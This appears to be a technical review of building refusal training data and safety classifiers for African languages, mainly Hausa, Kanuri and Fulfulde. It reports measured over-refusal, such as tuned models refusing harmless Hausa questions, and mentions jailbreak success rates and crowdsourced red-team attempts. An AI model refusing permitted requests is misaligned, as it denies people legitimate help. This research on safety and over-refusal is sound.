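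Grok 3 also wrote the answers. It received each prompt with its label, answered the harmless ones helpfully and refused the harmful ones, giving a reason. Google's translation service then translated the scenarios, prompts and answers into the African languages, and native speakers checked and corrected the translations.

The annotators had judged safety from the English prompts, so an "unsafe" label is correct for the Hausa version only if the prompt is still harmful after translation. The reviewers had to check for that too.

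The Hausa set has 1,964 prompts, 72 fewer than it would have with four for each of its 509 scenarios. Azime and colleagues attribute such shortfalls to quality filtering and to prompts that the model refused to write. Few Hausa prompts were therefore lost to refusals once the team had chosen Grok 3. They set aside 996 of the Hausa prompts for testing and made sure that none shared a scenario with the training prompts.

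The work took 30 annotators, ten language coordinators and five other staff. Using a model to write the prompts reduced the annotators' exposure to disturbing material, but it also meant that the examples of harm in all ten languages came from one model. By contrast, Nigerian data collectors wrote the local prompts in TukaBench, and 155 experts in various fields wrote the queries in *UbuntuGuard* (2026), which tests whether classifiers can apply written safety policies in African languages.

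### What translation does to harmful text

Translation tends to make harmful text milder. Lemofouet and colleagues saw this when they machine-translated English prompts into Hausa, and Verma and colleagues report it in the opposite direction. Their interviewers, who heard most of the stereotypes in African languages and wrote them down in English, noticed that the English versions were often less offensive. Nobody measured this impression, and it wasn't specific to Hausa. Because people did this translating, better software may not solve the whole problem.

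If a softened example is still labeled "unsafe", it teaches the model to refuse a mild request, which encourages over-refusal. Softening also removes the harsher wording that a real user might choose, so the model may miss harmful requests that use it.

Translation also distorts idioms. In a typical case, mentioned earlier, a phrase about stealing a car became one about warming it up. The translated sentence reads well, so only someone who compares it with the original will notice that it no longer describes a crime. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a systematic review, cites a 2026 study which found that harms made up of several parts often change meaning in translation, so safety systems miss them.

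Small spelling errors can also change a word's meaning. In Hausa, *ƙarya* means "a lie" and *karya* means "to break", and they differ only in the hook on the first letter. AfriGuard instructed reviewers to reject translations with wrong or missing marks of this kind. But Verma and colleagues point out that standard keyboards lack many of the characters that African languages need, so people often type without them. A classifier trained only on corrected Hausa may do worse on Hausa as people type it. Developers probably need both spellings in the training data.

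Some errors survive review. In AfriGuard's Swahili training data, a harmless answer about registering a charity mentions a list of "promoters", meaning the founders. The Swahili version uses *watangazaji*, which means announcers or advertisers. This mistake does little harm in an answer about paperwork, but a similar one in a refusal could leave the user unsure what the model had declined to do.

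Some AI safety terms have no accepted translation. In *epistemic exclusion of the hausa language in ai safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a Hausa translator describes borrowing words or using the closest available phrase because Hausa had no established words for the ideas. Often the meaning did not come across. Instructions for annotators and explanations of refusals are likely to have the same problem.

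Even a perfect translation covers only the harms that the original writers thought of. In a Hausa example from the review, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b described toxic local products as safe for people. An English list of harmful requests is unlikely to mention those products, so translating it would not reveal the problem.

So besides correcting grammar, the editor has to keep a prompt's harmful purpose as clear as it was in English, replace idioms with equivalents that local people use, and choose names and institutions that fit the place. The editor also has to make sure that a translated refusal still declines the request. If the meaning of a prompt has shifted, someone has to label it again.

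This repair seems worthwhile. The review describes a Hindi project in which 40,000 carefully filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. It also reports that carelessly translated training data made a Singaporean classifier worse.

Other evidence favours translation. In a 2025 study that the review covers, Bell and colleagues translated possibly offensive text into English before classifying it, which worked better than a multilingual classifier for most low-resource languages. The two findings are compatible because a classifier can often reach the right label from a clumsy translation, while a model trained on clumsy text may learn to write that way.

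### Missing benchmarks

The same review narrowed about 1,500 papers on language model safety in low-resource and multilingual settings to 50, and it names only three benchmarks for African languages. These are Faruna's LSR, which has 14 prompts per language; UbuntuGuard; and Uhura, which mostly tests whether models answer science questions correctly and truthfully, a different skill from refusing.

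Other regions have far more safety training data than Africa. The review describes a set of 266,000 prompts for Southeast Asian languages and another of 386,000 examples in nine languages, including Hindi and Thai. AfriGuard is less than a tenth the size of either set.

The review may have missed some work. It includes only papers in English, and Claude Sonnet did much of the screening, although the researchers checked the papers it excluded and found none they needed. The field is also moving quickly. In July 2026 the *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, from the mobile phone industry's trade body GSMA, added 4,216 tests. Public competitions can produce a lot of material quickly, but someone still has to sort it. People on Zindi, a data-science competition platform, had submitted more than 42,000 attempts to make models misbehave, and only about one in ten made it into the benchmark.

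AfriGuard-XL, the larger version of AfriGuard, almost certainly contains no Kanuri or Fulfulde. Azime and colleagues had a model write new material about 40 countries, and they neither translated it into African languages nor had people annotate it. In an appendix they describe the data as "English-only", though in one passage they refer to "40+ African language varieties", which could well include Fulfulde. Some of the English prompts may concern places where people speak Kanuri or Fulfulde.

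Neither language is in AfriGuard itself, TukaBench, LSR, LoDNA or SAFARI. The most likely exceptions, if there are any, are UbuntuGuard and the GSMA benchmark. The GSMA benchmark covers eight languages, including Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba, according to Tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*. Even if Migone's 78 languages include either one, a speaker would still have to check the machine-translated prompts before anyone trained a model on them.

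### Extra obstacles in Kanuri and Fulfulde

AfriGuard's reviewers corrected machine translations of English material instead of translating from scratch. Google Translate has supported Kanuri only since 2024, so before then a team would have had to translate everything into Kanuri by hand. Few translated Kanuri sentences exist to train it on, so editors will probably have to correct more than they do in Hausa. Language models get the meaning right in Kanuri more often than the grammar, which is mildly encouraging because an editor can spot bad grammar more easily than a missing threat.

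Word counts understate how hard it is to find clean text. Web collections rely on software to classify each page by language, and even a tiny error rate matters when one language is far more common than another. The HPLT collection has about 4.4 billion English pages. If the software mislabeled one English page in a million as Kanuri, it would add about 4,400 English pages to a Kanuri collection that has only 2,717 pages.

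Oepen and colleagues had readers check samples in 23 languages. Between 4 and 11 per cent of the Yoruba pages were in another language. For Bosnian, which is very similar to Serbian, the figure was 66 to 75 per cent. The samples included no Kanuri or Fulfulde. A safety team that wants to use this text should have a speaker of the language read a sample first.

Dialects and scripts divide the small amount of text further. Shaw and colleagues worked only with Yerwa, the Kanuri dialect on which the standard spelling is based, and a safety dataset would probably also cover only Yerwa. It is unknown how well a classifier trained on it would protect someone who writes in Manga, the other main dialect.

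The HPLT collection has 245 pages of Kanuri in Arabic script. For Fulfulde, it lists only the Nigerian variety in Latin script. It has no category for Maasina Fulfulde, Pulaar, or text in the Adlam script. The collection's software must either discard such pages or file them under another heading, so developers who rely on it will not find them.

Reviewers may be the scarcest resource. Many fluent speakers have never learned to write their language well, because schools and offices use another one. Verma and colleagues found this among their interviewers in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Except in Swahili, the interviewers wrote the answers in English, and professional linguists later translated them back. A Kanuri safety project could collect examples of harm by telephone in the same way, but would still need people who write Kanuri well enough to correct the final text. Shaw and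 colleagues used three native speakers to translate, translate back into English and judge fluency. AfriGuard had three annotators and a coordinator for each language.

A lack of web text alone does not explain why Fulfulde has no safety dataset. Nigerian Fulfulde has about as much text in the HPLT collection as Twi (4.7 million words) and Wolof (5.5 million), yet AfriGuard has about 2,000 prompts in each of those two languages. Azime and colleagues chose languages partly based on whether qualified annotators were available, and they recruited through an African AI research community, which may have fewer members who speak Kanuri or Fulfulde.

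Much of the English material needed to build safety data in Kanuri and Fulfulde already exists. The scenarios behind the Hausa prompts cover Nigeria, Niger, Chad and Cameroon, where most Kanuri speakers and many Fulfulde speakers live. A team could begin with those prompts, ask speakers which local harms are missing, and spend most of its money on translation and review.

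## Teaching a model to refuse with little data

Developers can teach refusals from examples in two stages, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Hausa has a few thousand suitable examples. For languages with none, researchers have tried to extend the refusals a model learned in English to the new language without writing any answers in it.

### How the two stages work

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make each token of an example answer more probable. If the answer is a polite refusal in good Hausa, the model learns from it both to refuse and how to word the refusal.

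DPO uses a prompt with two answers, one better than the other. For each pair, training tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(better) ÷ P(worse)) − log(P₀(better) ÷ P₀(worse))])

P is the probability the model now gives an answer, and P₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before DPO began. β sets how much a change from P₀ to P counts, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model favours the better answer by a wider margin than the frozen copy did.

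Suppose the frozen copy gives a refusal a probability of 2 in a million and a harmful answer 1 in a million, a ratio of 2. If training raises the refusal to 20 in a million and leaves the harmful answer unchanged, the ratio becomes 20 and, with β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58. The ratio and the loss are the same if the refusal drops to 1 in a million and the harmful answer to 1 in 20 million, although the model is then less likely to write the good refusal than before training. DPO can therefore make a model favour refusals over harmful answers more strongly without improving its Hausa, and might make the Hausa worse.

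### The HausaSafeLM experiment

Lemofouet and colleagues built HausaSafeLM from PKU-SafeRLHF, an English collection of about 70,000 prompts with two answers each. They kept about 10,000 prompts in six broad groups of harm, such as criminal activity and hate speech, and translated the prompts and answers with Google Translate. Human editors corrected 3,000 of the examples by fixing the grammar, restoring harmful meaning lost in translation, adjusting the formality, and replacing Western organisations and situations with local ones. The other 7,000 examples remained unedited.

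The team then trained four versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the small model that had seemed perfectly safe before tuning because it could barely write Hausa. Two versions had only supervised fine-tuning, one on the 3,000 corrected examples and one on all 10,000. The other two also had DPO. To save computing power, the team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them.

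Gemini graded every version on the same 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. The table leaves out the refusal rate, which was 1.000 for all five. Each measure runs from 0 to 1.

| Version | Over-refusal | Helpfulness | Hausa quality, harmful prompts | Hausa quality, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.096 | 0.256 | 0.021 | 0.165 |
| Fine-tuned on 3,000 | 0.405 | 0.180 | 0.238 | 0.2025 |
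| Fine-tuned on 10,000 | 0.245 | 0.260 | 0.350 | 0.2675 |
| Fine-tuning and DPO on 3,000 | 0.110 | 0.255 | 0.023 | 0.1425 |
| Fine-tuning and DPO on 10,000 | 0.110 | 0.235 | 0.036 | 0.1325 |

The last column is provisional for the trained versions, because Lemofouet and colleagues had not yet checked those figures against their logs.

Fine-tuning improved the model's Hausa. The share of answers to harmful prompts that Gemini rated medium or high in quality rose from under 4 per cent to 32 per cent with 3,000 examples and 45 per cent with 10,000. But the version trained on 3,000 examples also refused 81 of the 200 harmless prompts, including a question about the name of Kano's ruler. This is probably because every prompt in HausaSafeLM belongs to a category of harm, so the model had few examples of Hausa questions that called for a helpful answer.

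Training on all 10,000 examples reduced over-refusal to 49 of the 200 harmless prompts, but it did not make the model noticeably more helpful than the untuned one. Even the score of 0.260 overstates its helpfulness. This version invented a name for the ruler of Kano and described a millet dish as an organisation that looks after animals, yet Gemini marked both answers as helpful and their Hausa as high quality.

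Adding DPO reduced over-refusal to 0.110 but undid the improvement in the Hausa. Gemini rated 94 to 95 per cent of the answers to harmful prompts as low-quality, and the published examples are mostly unreadable. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that a model learns how to refuse from fine-tuning and when to refuse from DPO. They attribute the poor Hausa to the DPO formula, which rewards a preference between two answers, not fluency.

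The results support the conclusion about fine-tuning much better than the one about DPO. Both DPO versions score almost the same as the untuned model on every measure, and their sample answers are similar too. Both switched to Chinese when asked about the millet dish, as the untuned model had. DPO started from the fine-tuned model, so both versions should have kept some of that model's improvement in Hausa.

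A technical mistake could explain this result. If the team loaded the DPO matrices during testing but not the fine-tuning ones, the model would behave much like the untuned one. Overly aggressive training could also have erased what the model learned in fine-tuning. In either case, the low over-refusal rate may not come from better judgement, since the untuned model also rarely refused harmless questions and mostly failed to answer them.

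### Why more translated data helped only fine-tuning

A model can learn something from any reasonable answer during fine-tuning, so the 7,000 uncorrected examples gave it more varied Hausa to imitate. With DPO, the model learns only from the difference between two answers. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, both answers in the uncorrected pairs were safe and differed mainly in quality, so the pairs contained little information about when to refuse.

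The corrected and uncorrected examples came from the same filtered pool, so translation may have caused part of this problem. If Google Translate softened an unsafe answer until it looked safe, an editor could restore the contrast in the 3,000 corrected pairs, but nobody edited the other 7,000.

In this experiment, adding many rough examples to a smaller set of good ones helped fine-tuning. The experiment cannot show whether quality matters more than quantity, because the team did not train a version on 3,000 uncorrected examples.

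DPO worked better in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), which applied it to 12 European languages. Training on English alone did not make models safe in the other languages, even for the same kinds of harm, but training on several languages improved safety without lowering scores on a general-knowledge test. Most models write those languages far better than Qwen2.5-7B writes Hausa, so DPO was less likely to damage their fluency.

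Developers who cannot collect good pairs of preferred and rejected answers could use Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes a project in Singlish, the English-based vernacular of Singapore, that cut toxicity by 99 per cent by combining this method with fine-tuning. Nobody has published a similar test in Hausa.

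### Fine-tuning on AfriGuard

Half of AfriGuard's prompts are harmless and have helpful answers, which avoids one weakness of HausaSafeLM. Azime and colleagues used AfriGuard to train Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual model from Cohere, and AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, a Qwen model adapted to African languages. They trained on 46,306 examples, including English material from AfriGuard-XL. AfriGuard's own training prompts include only about 9,600 in African languages, 948 of them in Hausa.

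The team compared a plain format, which taught the model to answer directly, with a structured format, which taught it to write a safe or unsafe label and a category of harm before the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the results from 0 to 100, and the African-language scores below are averages over ten languages.

| Model and training | Safety: African | Safety: English | Cultural understanding: African | Language quality: African |
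|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriqueQwen, before | 50.5 | 70.5 | 58.2 | 39.4 |
| AfriqueQwen, plain | 73.9 | 83.0 | 47.8 | 55.0 |
| AfriqueQwen, structured | 38.5 | 65.0 | 32.9 | 19.1 |
| Tiny Aya, before | 50.3 | 78.4 | 44.0 | 35.3 |
| Tiny Aya, plain | 68.7 | 84.4 | 43.8 | 47.3 |
| Tiny Aya, structured | 66.4 | 84.5 | 42.6 | 46.0 |

Plain training raised safety by 23 points in AfriqueQwen and 18 in Tiny Aya, and both models also wrote better. Refusing everything would not have produced these scores, because GPT-5.6 Sol also marked down refusals of harmless requests. Tiny Aya's F1 score for labelling African-language prompts safe or unsafe rose from 75.5 to 86.8 per cent, although the plain examples contained no such labels. It apparently learned something about recognising harm as well as writing refusals.

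However, plain training lowered AfriqueQwen's cultural understanding score by 10 points, and structured training lowered all its scores in the table. With structured training, its safety score in African languages fell by 12 points, its language score halved, and it became less safe in English too. Its answers got worse even though it became better at naming the category of harm in a prompt and somewhat better at labelling prompts safe or unsafe. Azime and colleagues noticed that the model had learned the format too rigidly and kept writing the safety label first even when the instructions asked for something else. Tiny Aya did not have this problem, so a developer would have to test both formats on the model they want to train.

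Using Grok 3's answers in AfriGuard was a sensible way to save resources, but it depends on careful human review. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes a project that trained open models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. Without filtering, ambiguous refusals in the training data raised the jailbreak success rate by up to 16.6 percentage points.

### Matching translated prompts to English

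The multilingual consistency loss needs no answers in the new language. In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with 2,835 harmful English prompts, each with a safe and an unsafe English answer. They used GPT-4o to translate only the prompts into Swahili and eight other languages. While training the model with ordinary DPO on the English answers, they added the consistency loss, which pushed the model to represent all versions of a prompt similarly.

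For each version, the method takes the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, passes it through a small trainable layer and scales the result to length 1. It then computes the singular values of the whole set, which measure how much of the set lies along each of several perpendicular directions. The extra term is:

consistency loss = −log(e^(s₁/τ) ÷ [e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ) + …])

s₁ is the largest singular value, the other terms cover the remaining ones, and τ controls how sharply the formula separates them. With just English and Swahili, the two states have singular values of 1 and 1 if they are at right angles, and 1.41 and 0 if they point the same way. With τ at 0.2, the loss falls from 0.69 in the first case to almost zero in the second. Once the Swahili state resembles the English one, the refusal learned in English should carry over to Swahili.

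In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of Swahili answers graded safe rose from 6 to 93 per cent, while DPO on English alone raised it only to 7 per cent. On a second test, MultiJail, the attack success rate in Swahili fell from 31 to under 1 per cent. Gemma 2 9B was already safe in Swahili, but its safety rate in Kurdish rose from 19 to 95 per cent.

The starting safety rate of 6 per cent probably exaggerates the danger. With MPO, a competing method, Qwen's Swahili safety rate was only 4 per cent on the first test, yet attacks succeeded only 0.3 per cent of the time on MultiJail, which labels irrelevant or unnatural answers separately. The first test therefore seems to have counted many such answers as unsafe. If so, much of the gain came from replacing muddled Swahili with clear refusals.

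Many of the new refusals were in English. Bu and colleagues report that the trained model often replied in English to prompts in low-resource languages, and that uncertainty about the language led it to block requests. They did not measure over-refusal. This is a serious omission because the training prompts were all harmful, and the same uncertainty might lead the model to block a harmless question in Swahili.

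Lemofouet and colleagues tested the models' general knowledge with multiple-choice questions in 14 languages. Qwen's average score fell from 55.2 to 52.7 per cent, while Gemma's rose from 49.3 to 54.6 per cent. They say the method carries safety to Swahili and Yoruba, but Yoruba appears only in this general-knowledge test, so the method's effect on refusals in Yoruba is unknown.

Bu and colleagues also deliberately damaged the training translations, cutting off text or inserting irrelevant material in 30 per cent of the sentences. The average safety rate stayed at about 96 per cent, but the general knowledge score fell to 45.8 per cent. The stable safety rate is encouraging for languages with poor machine translation. However, the model may have learned to refuse any unfamiliar-looking text, whatever it meant, and only testing it on harmless prompts could rule that out.

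### Editing a small part of the model

Sparse weight editing changes a model by calculation, without a training run. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, machine-translated harmful and harmless English prompts into seven languages. They looked for "safety neurons", units inside the model whose output is much higher on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. They then calculated a change, Δ, to the weights feeding those neurons that would make this sum as small as possible:

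‖X_harmful Δ − D‖² + γ‖X_harmless Δ‖² + λ‖Δ‖²

Each X contains the inputs the neurons receive from one group of prompts, and D is the gap between the neurons' output in the low-resource language and their output in English. The first term is small when the edit closes that gap, the second when harmless prompts are unaffected, and the third when the edit is small. The settings γ and λ weight the last two terms. Liang and colleagues also limited the edit to a few independent directions so that it would not fit chance patterns in a small sample.

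None of the languages tested was African. In Qwen2.5-7B, the edit reduced unsafe answers to 313 harmful prompts from 98 to 60 in Bengali, from 48 to 24 in Hebrew and from 16 to 3 in English. The reduction was about 40 per cent in Bengali, where the model was weakest, and about 80 per cent in English. Combining the edit with MPO left 11 unsafe answers in Bengali, compared with 25 for MPO alone, but MPO needs translated answers. In two Llama models, the edit slightly increased unsafe answers in Hebrew, from 109 to 115 in one and from 39 to 46 in the other.

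The training usually reduced general ability only slightly. Qwen2.5-7B lost less than half a point on both multilingual mathematics and general knowledge. But when Liang and colleagues left out one of their two sets of examples, a small Llama model's mathematics score fell from 18.6 to 0.1 per cent and its unsafe answers rose from 28 to 69 per cent. They did not measure over-refusal or the fluency of the answers.

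### Adding the refusal direction while the model runs

LSR-Anchoring leaves the weights alone and changes the model's internal state as it answers. Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, calculated a refusal direction from 100 harmful and 50 harmless English prompts. At one layer, the method then applies this rule:

h′ = h + max(0, α − h · v) × v

Here h is the state, v is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and h · v is how far h already lies along v. If α is 5, the method adds 4 units of v when h · v is 1, and nothing when h · v is 5 or more. The rule therefore sets α as the minimum level of the refusal signal for every prompt, including harmless ones.

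The results for Hausa in Qwen2.5-7B show the drawback. The first column is α, and the harmful column is the original refusal rate of 4 per cent plus the reported gain.

| Strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 2% |
| 30 | 26% | 12% |
| 50 | 45% | 34% |
| 70 | 55% | 50% |

At the highest setting, the model refused harmless Hausa prompts almost as often as harmful ones. In Igala, the same setting raised refusals of harmful prompts to 51 per cent and left refusals of harmless ones at 6 per cent. Faruna's summary puts the harm to legitimate use in Qwen below 8 per cent, which fits the Igala result but not the Hausa one.

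The refusal rate of Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model, rose by 96 percentage points in Hausa and 100 in Yoruba. Faruna did not measure how often this model refused harmless prompts, so it is unclear how good these results are. The method made Llama 3 8B refuse 98 per cent of harmless Hausa prompts. A narrower version, which uses a single learned feature instead of the average direction, raised the Hausa refusal rate by 53 points and changed the model's output less, but Faruna did not directly test it for over-refusal either.

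The figures for Llama 3 8B in Hausa are inconsistent, because a starting refusal rate of 22 per cent and a gain of 82 points would add up to 104 per cent. Faruna read 128 answers and found that most "refusals" from the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models were statements of uncertainty about the language, so the reported gains in small models are upper limits. In the 70-billion-parameter model, 92 per cent of the flagged Yoruba refusals were genuine.

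Aziz and colleagues had better results with another method that adjusts the model's internal state. Their method raised the average refusal rate across six low-resource languages, none of them Hausa, from 43.9 to 67.2 per cent for harmful prompts and only from 9.9 to 12.7 per cent for harmless ones. Adding a refusal signal therefore need not cause widespread over-refusal.

Oppong and colleagues found that the English refusal direction is weak in Hausa, but these methods may still work because they supply the missing signal. The language used to calculate the direction matters, though. Ivanova found that directions calculated from Bashkir and Tajik prompts did not reliably control refusals in any language tested, unlike the English direction, so a team working on Kanuri should probably start with the English one.

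### If the model cannot understand Kanuri or Fulfulde

None of these methods has a published test in Kanuri or Fulfulde. The three that need no answers connect a request to refusals the model learned in English. They can single out harmful requests only if the model's internal state differs between harmful and harmless ones.

Weight editing can push harmless prompts towards refusal when a model barely understands the language. Suppose a model understands so little Kanuri that harmful and harmless prompts produce the same inputs to its safety neurons. The formula's first term then rewards changing the neurons' response to those inputs, while the second penalises it. Ignoring the limit on the edit's size, the best compromise moves both groups 1 ÷ (1 + γ) of the way towards refusal. With γ at 1, every Kanuri prompt moves halfway, harmful or not. LSR-Anchoring would also push both groups towards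 refusal, and its consistency loss might teach the model to treat Kanuri itself as a sign of harm.

Plain fine-tuning on a balanced set seems the best first choice for a model that already understands much of the language. AfriGuard's gains came with about 950 training prompts in each African language, which a Kanuri or Fulfulde team could realistically translate and check. However, Azime and colleagues give results by language only for labelling prompts. They average the scores for answers across languages, so the results don't show how much safer the answers became in Wolof. Wolof would be the most useful comparison because it has about as much web text as Nigerian Fulfulde.

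The consistency loss is a reasonable second choice, and it takes less work because speakers would need to check only the prompts. A team should add harmless prompts to the training set and test for over-refusal with a separate set of harmless prompts. LSR-Anchoring takes the least work to try on an open model, but the Hausa results in Qwen2.5-7B are a strong reason not to rely on it in a small model.

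A model that barely understands Kanuri first needs more training in the language, but that training can weaken safety. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* cites experiments by Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) in which teaching models a new language weakened their refusals even though all the training data was harmless. As a possible remedy, the review describes how Shin and Hwang (2026) copied safety-related layers from a model with good refusals into one specialised in a low-resource language. This improved safety on MultiJail and preserved general ability, but nobody has tried it in Kanuri or Fulfulde.

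Until a model can follow ordinary Kanuri questions, a short message written by a native speaker saying that the chatbot does not yet work in Kanuri would be more honest than a trained refusal. The user would still get no help, but someone with a harmless question would not be told that it was dangerous.

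## How well safety classifiers work in African languages

Many widely used safety classifiers did little better than guessing when researchers tested them in Hausa and nine other African languages, and the developers of most don't claim that their classifiers work in any language of sub-Saharan Africa. Classifiers are still an attractive remedy for weak refusals because they are separate from the chatbots they protect, so a developer can add one for Hausa or Kanuri without retraining the chatbot.

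### From text to score to block

Some classifiers are language models that write their verdict as text. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes how Llama Guard 4 does this. The developer sends it a conversation and a list of harm categories. It writes "safe" or "unsafe" on one line and, if the verdict is "unsafe", the codes of the relevant categories on the next. It assigns a probability to every possible first word before choosing one, so the developer can also get a score by dividing the probability of "unsafe" by the combined probability of "safe" and "unsafe".

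Other classifiers are encoders, smaller models that read text but write none. A final layer turns the encoder's internal state into two numbers, u for unsafe and s for safe, and the score is:

score = e^u ÷ (e^u + e^s)

If u is 2 and s is 0, the score is 0.88, so the product blocks the message when the threshold is 0.8. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones.

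Suppose the developer chose a threshold of 0.8 after testing in English. The same request in Hausa gets a u of only 0.4, perhaps because the encoder was trained on little Hausa text, and its score is 0.60. That score still favours "unsafe", but it is below the threshold, so the message gets through. A threshold that works in English can therefore fail in Hausa even when the classifier detects some of the request's meaning.

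Alibaba's Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. Developers can choose a strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or a loose mode, which treats it as safe (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025).

### The languages developers list

Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* lists eight supported languages: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Llama Guard 4 supports the same languages for text, according to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*. For prompts that include an image, Meta recommends English text and leaves developers to test other languages. Google's *model card* for ShieldGemma describes it as available in English. NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* lists nine languages, of which Arabic is the only one that many Africans speak as a first language.

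PolyGuard covers 17 languages (Bansal and Mishra, 2025, *CREST*), but *UbuntuGuard* lists no African language in PolyGuard's data. Alibaba publishes Qwen3Guard's scores for English, Chinese and a larger multilingual test, where a single average covers 30 of the languages. This average can hide a language in which the classifier fails.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models apply whatever written policy a developer supplies. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports their scores on a general knowledge quiz in 14 languages, two of them African. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model averaged 80.9 per cent, with 72.7 per cent in Swahili and 60.2 per cent in Yoruba. OpenAI cautions that the quiz does not directly measure classification.

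A classifier may still work in a language its developer doesn't list, because its underlying model was usually trained on some text in many languages, but results vary widely. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports that on a multilingual test of toxic prompts, WildGuard's F1 score fell from 93.9 in English to 37.5 in a group of less common languages, while the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard's score fell only from 92.1 to 83.9.

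### AfriGuard's test of classifiers

The best evidence on Hausa comes from AfriGuard. Azime and colleagues used dedicated classifiers and general language models to label its prompts safe or unsafe, both in the African languages and in English translation.

The results are weighted F1 scores. For each label, F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), where precision is the share of items the classifier gives that label that it labels correctly, and recall is the share of items truly in that category that it finds. The weighted score averages the F1 scores for "safe" and "unsafe" in proportion to how common each category is. On a balanced test such as this one, random guessing scores about 50 per cent and labelling everything safe scores 33 per cent.

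Azime and colleagues report that nearly half of the dedicated classifiers scored 53.1 per cent or less in the African languages. Larger classifiers didn't always score higher. For example, ShieldGemma 9B, at 53.1 per cent, beat the version with three times as many parameters. The closed commercial models generally did well, although DeepSeek V4 Flash scored about 15 points lower in the African languages than in English. The best open model was AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, at 90.6 per cent.

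The smaller model, AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, scored slightly higher in African languages than in English, but its English score was only 41.8 per cent.

The test format may have hurt the dedicated classifiers. Azime and colleagues describe using the same instruction templates for all the models, but Google advises that ShieldGemma needs input in a specific pattern to perform best. Format cannot fully explain the results, though, because the dedicated classifiers did much better on the English translations.

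Two classifiers with the same F1 score can fail in opposite ways. In a hypothetical test with 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, one classifier flags 10 of the harmful prompts and nothing else, while another flags all 50 harmful prompts and 40 of the harmless ones. Both have a weighted F1 score of 52 per cent, but the first would let most harmful prompts through, while the second would block so many harmless ones that the product would be nearly unusable.

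Azime and colleagues found that Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harm in African languages, while the other dedicated classifiers tended to label harmless prompts unsafe. A developer who replaced Llama Guard with ShieldGemma might therefore miss less harm but flag more harmless prompts. The closed models made far fewer errors of either kind.

All these scores probably overstate how well the classifiers work, because AfriGuard has few borderline prompts. Harmless text that resembles abuse is harder to classify. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* tested the small Qwen3Guard in eleven languages, and in ten of them the model flagged 40 to 50 per cent of such text. It also flagged about 65 per cent of counter-speech, in which people answer or condemn hateful remarks. A classifier could also wrongly flag a message from someone in Maiduguri who quotes a threat in order to report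 it.

Azime and colleagues also asked the models to sort prompts into ten categories of harm. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5 had the highest average F1 score in African languages, at 54 per cent, followed by Gemini 3.6 Flash at 50. No dedicated classifier exceeded 33 per cent, and many scored below 10, partly because their own categories differ from the ten in the test. ShieldGemma, for example, covers only four kinds of harm. The general models also had trouble with some categories. Claude Opus 5 reached 85 per cent for intellectual property, but no model exceeded 17 per cent for ethical and moral risk, which includes manipulation and deception.

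A product can block a message without identifying its category, but it needs the category to respond differently to different harms, for example by offering a helpline number when someone mentions suicide.

### UbuntuGuard and written local policies

UbuntuGuard tests whether classifiers can apply rules written for a particular country. Its questions come from Google's Amplify Initiative, for which health workers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda wrote about sensitive subjects. GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules for each question. Two other models then wrote a pair of short conversations, one where the chatbot follows the policy and one where it breaks at least one rule.

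In one example, a young Nigerian who has heard that pastors are rich asks whether to become one. The policy forbids presenting the work as a route to quick wealth and requires a warning about schemes that offer instant ordination. The chatbot breaks the policy by suggesting that starting a ministry could be lucrative. The answer fits none of Llama Guard's categories, such as violent crime or hate, so a classifier with a fixed list would be unlikely to flag it. A written policy lets a developer cover such cases without training a new classifier.

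The researchers translated the conversations and their policies into African languages with Google Translate and scored the translations with an automatic grader. They kept a conversation only if it and its policy both scored above 70 per cent, a cut-off they chose after four native speakers had each checked 20 examples. That left 2,307 test conversations in ten languages. In Hausa, 278 of 468 conversations remained, mainly because the policies translated worse than the conversations did.

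The table gives F1 scores for ten of the 15 models.

| Model | All in English | African conversation, English policy | All in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
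| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 671B | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

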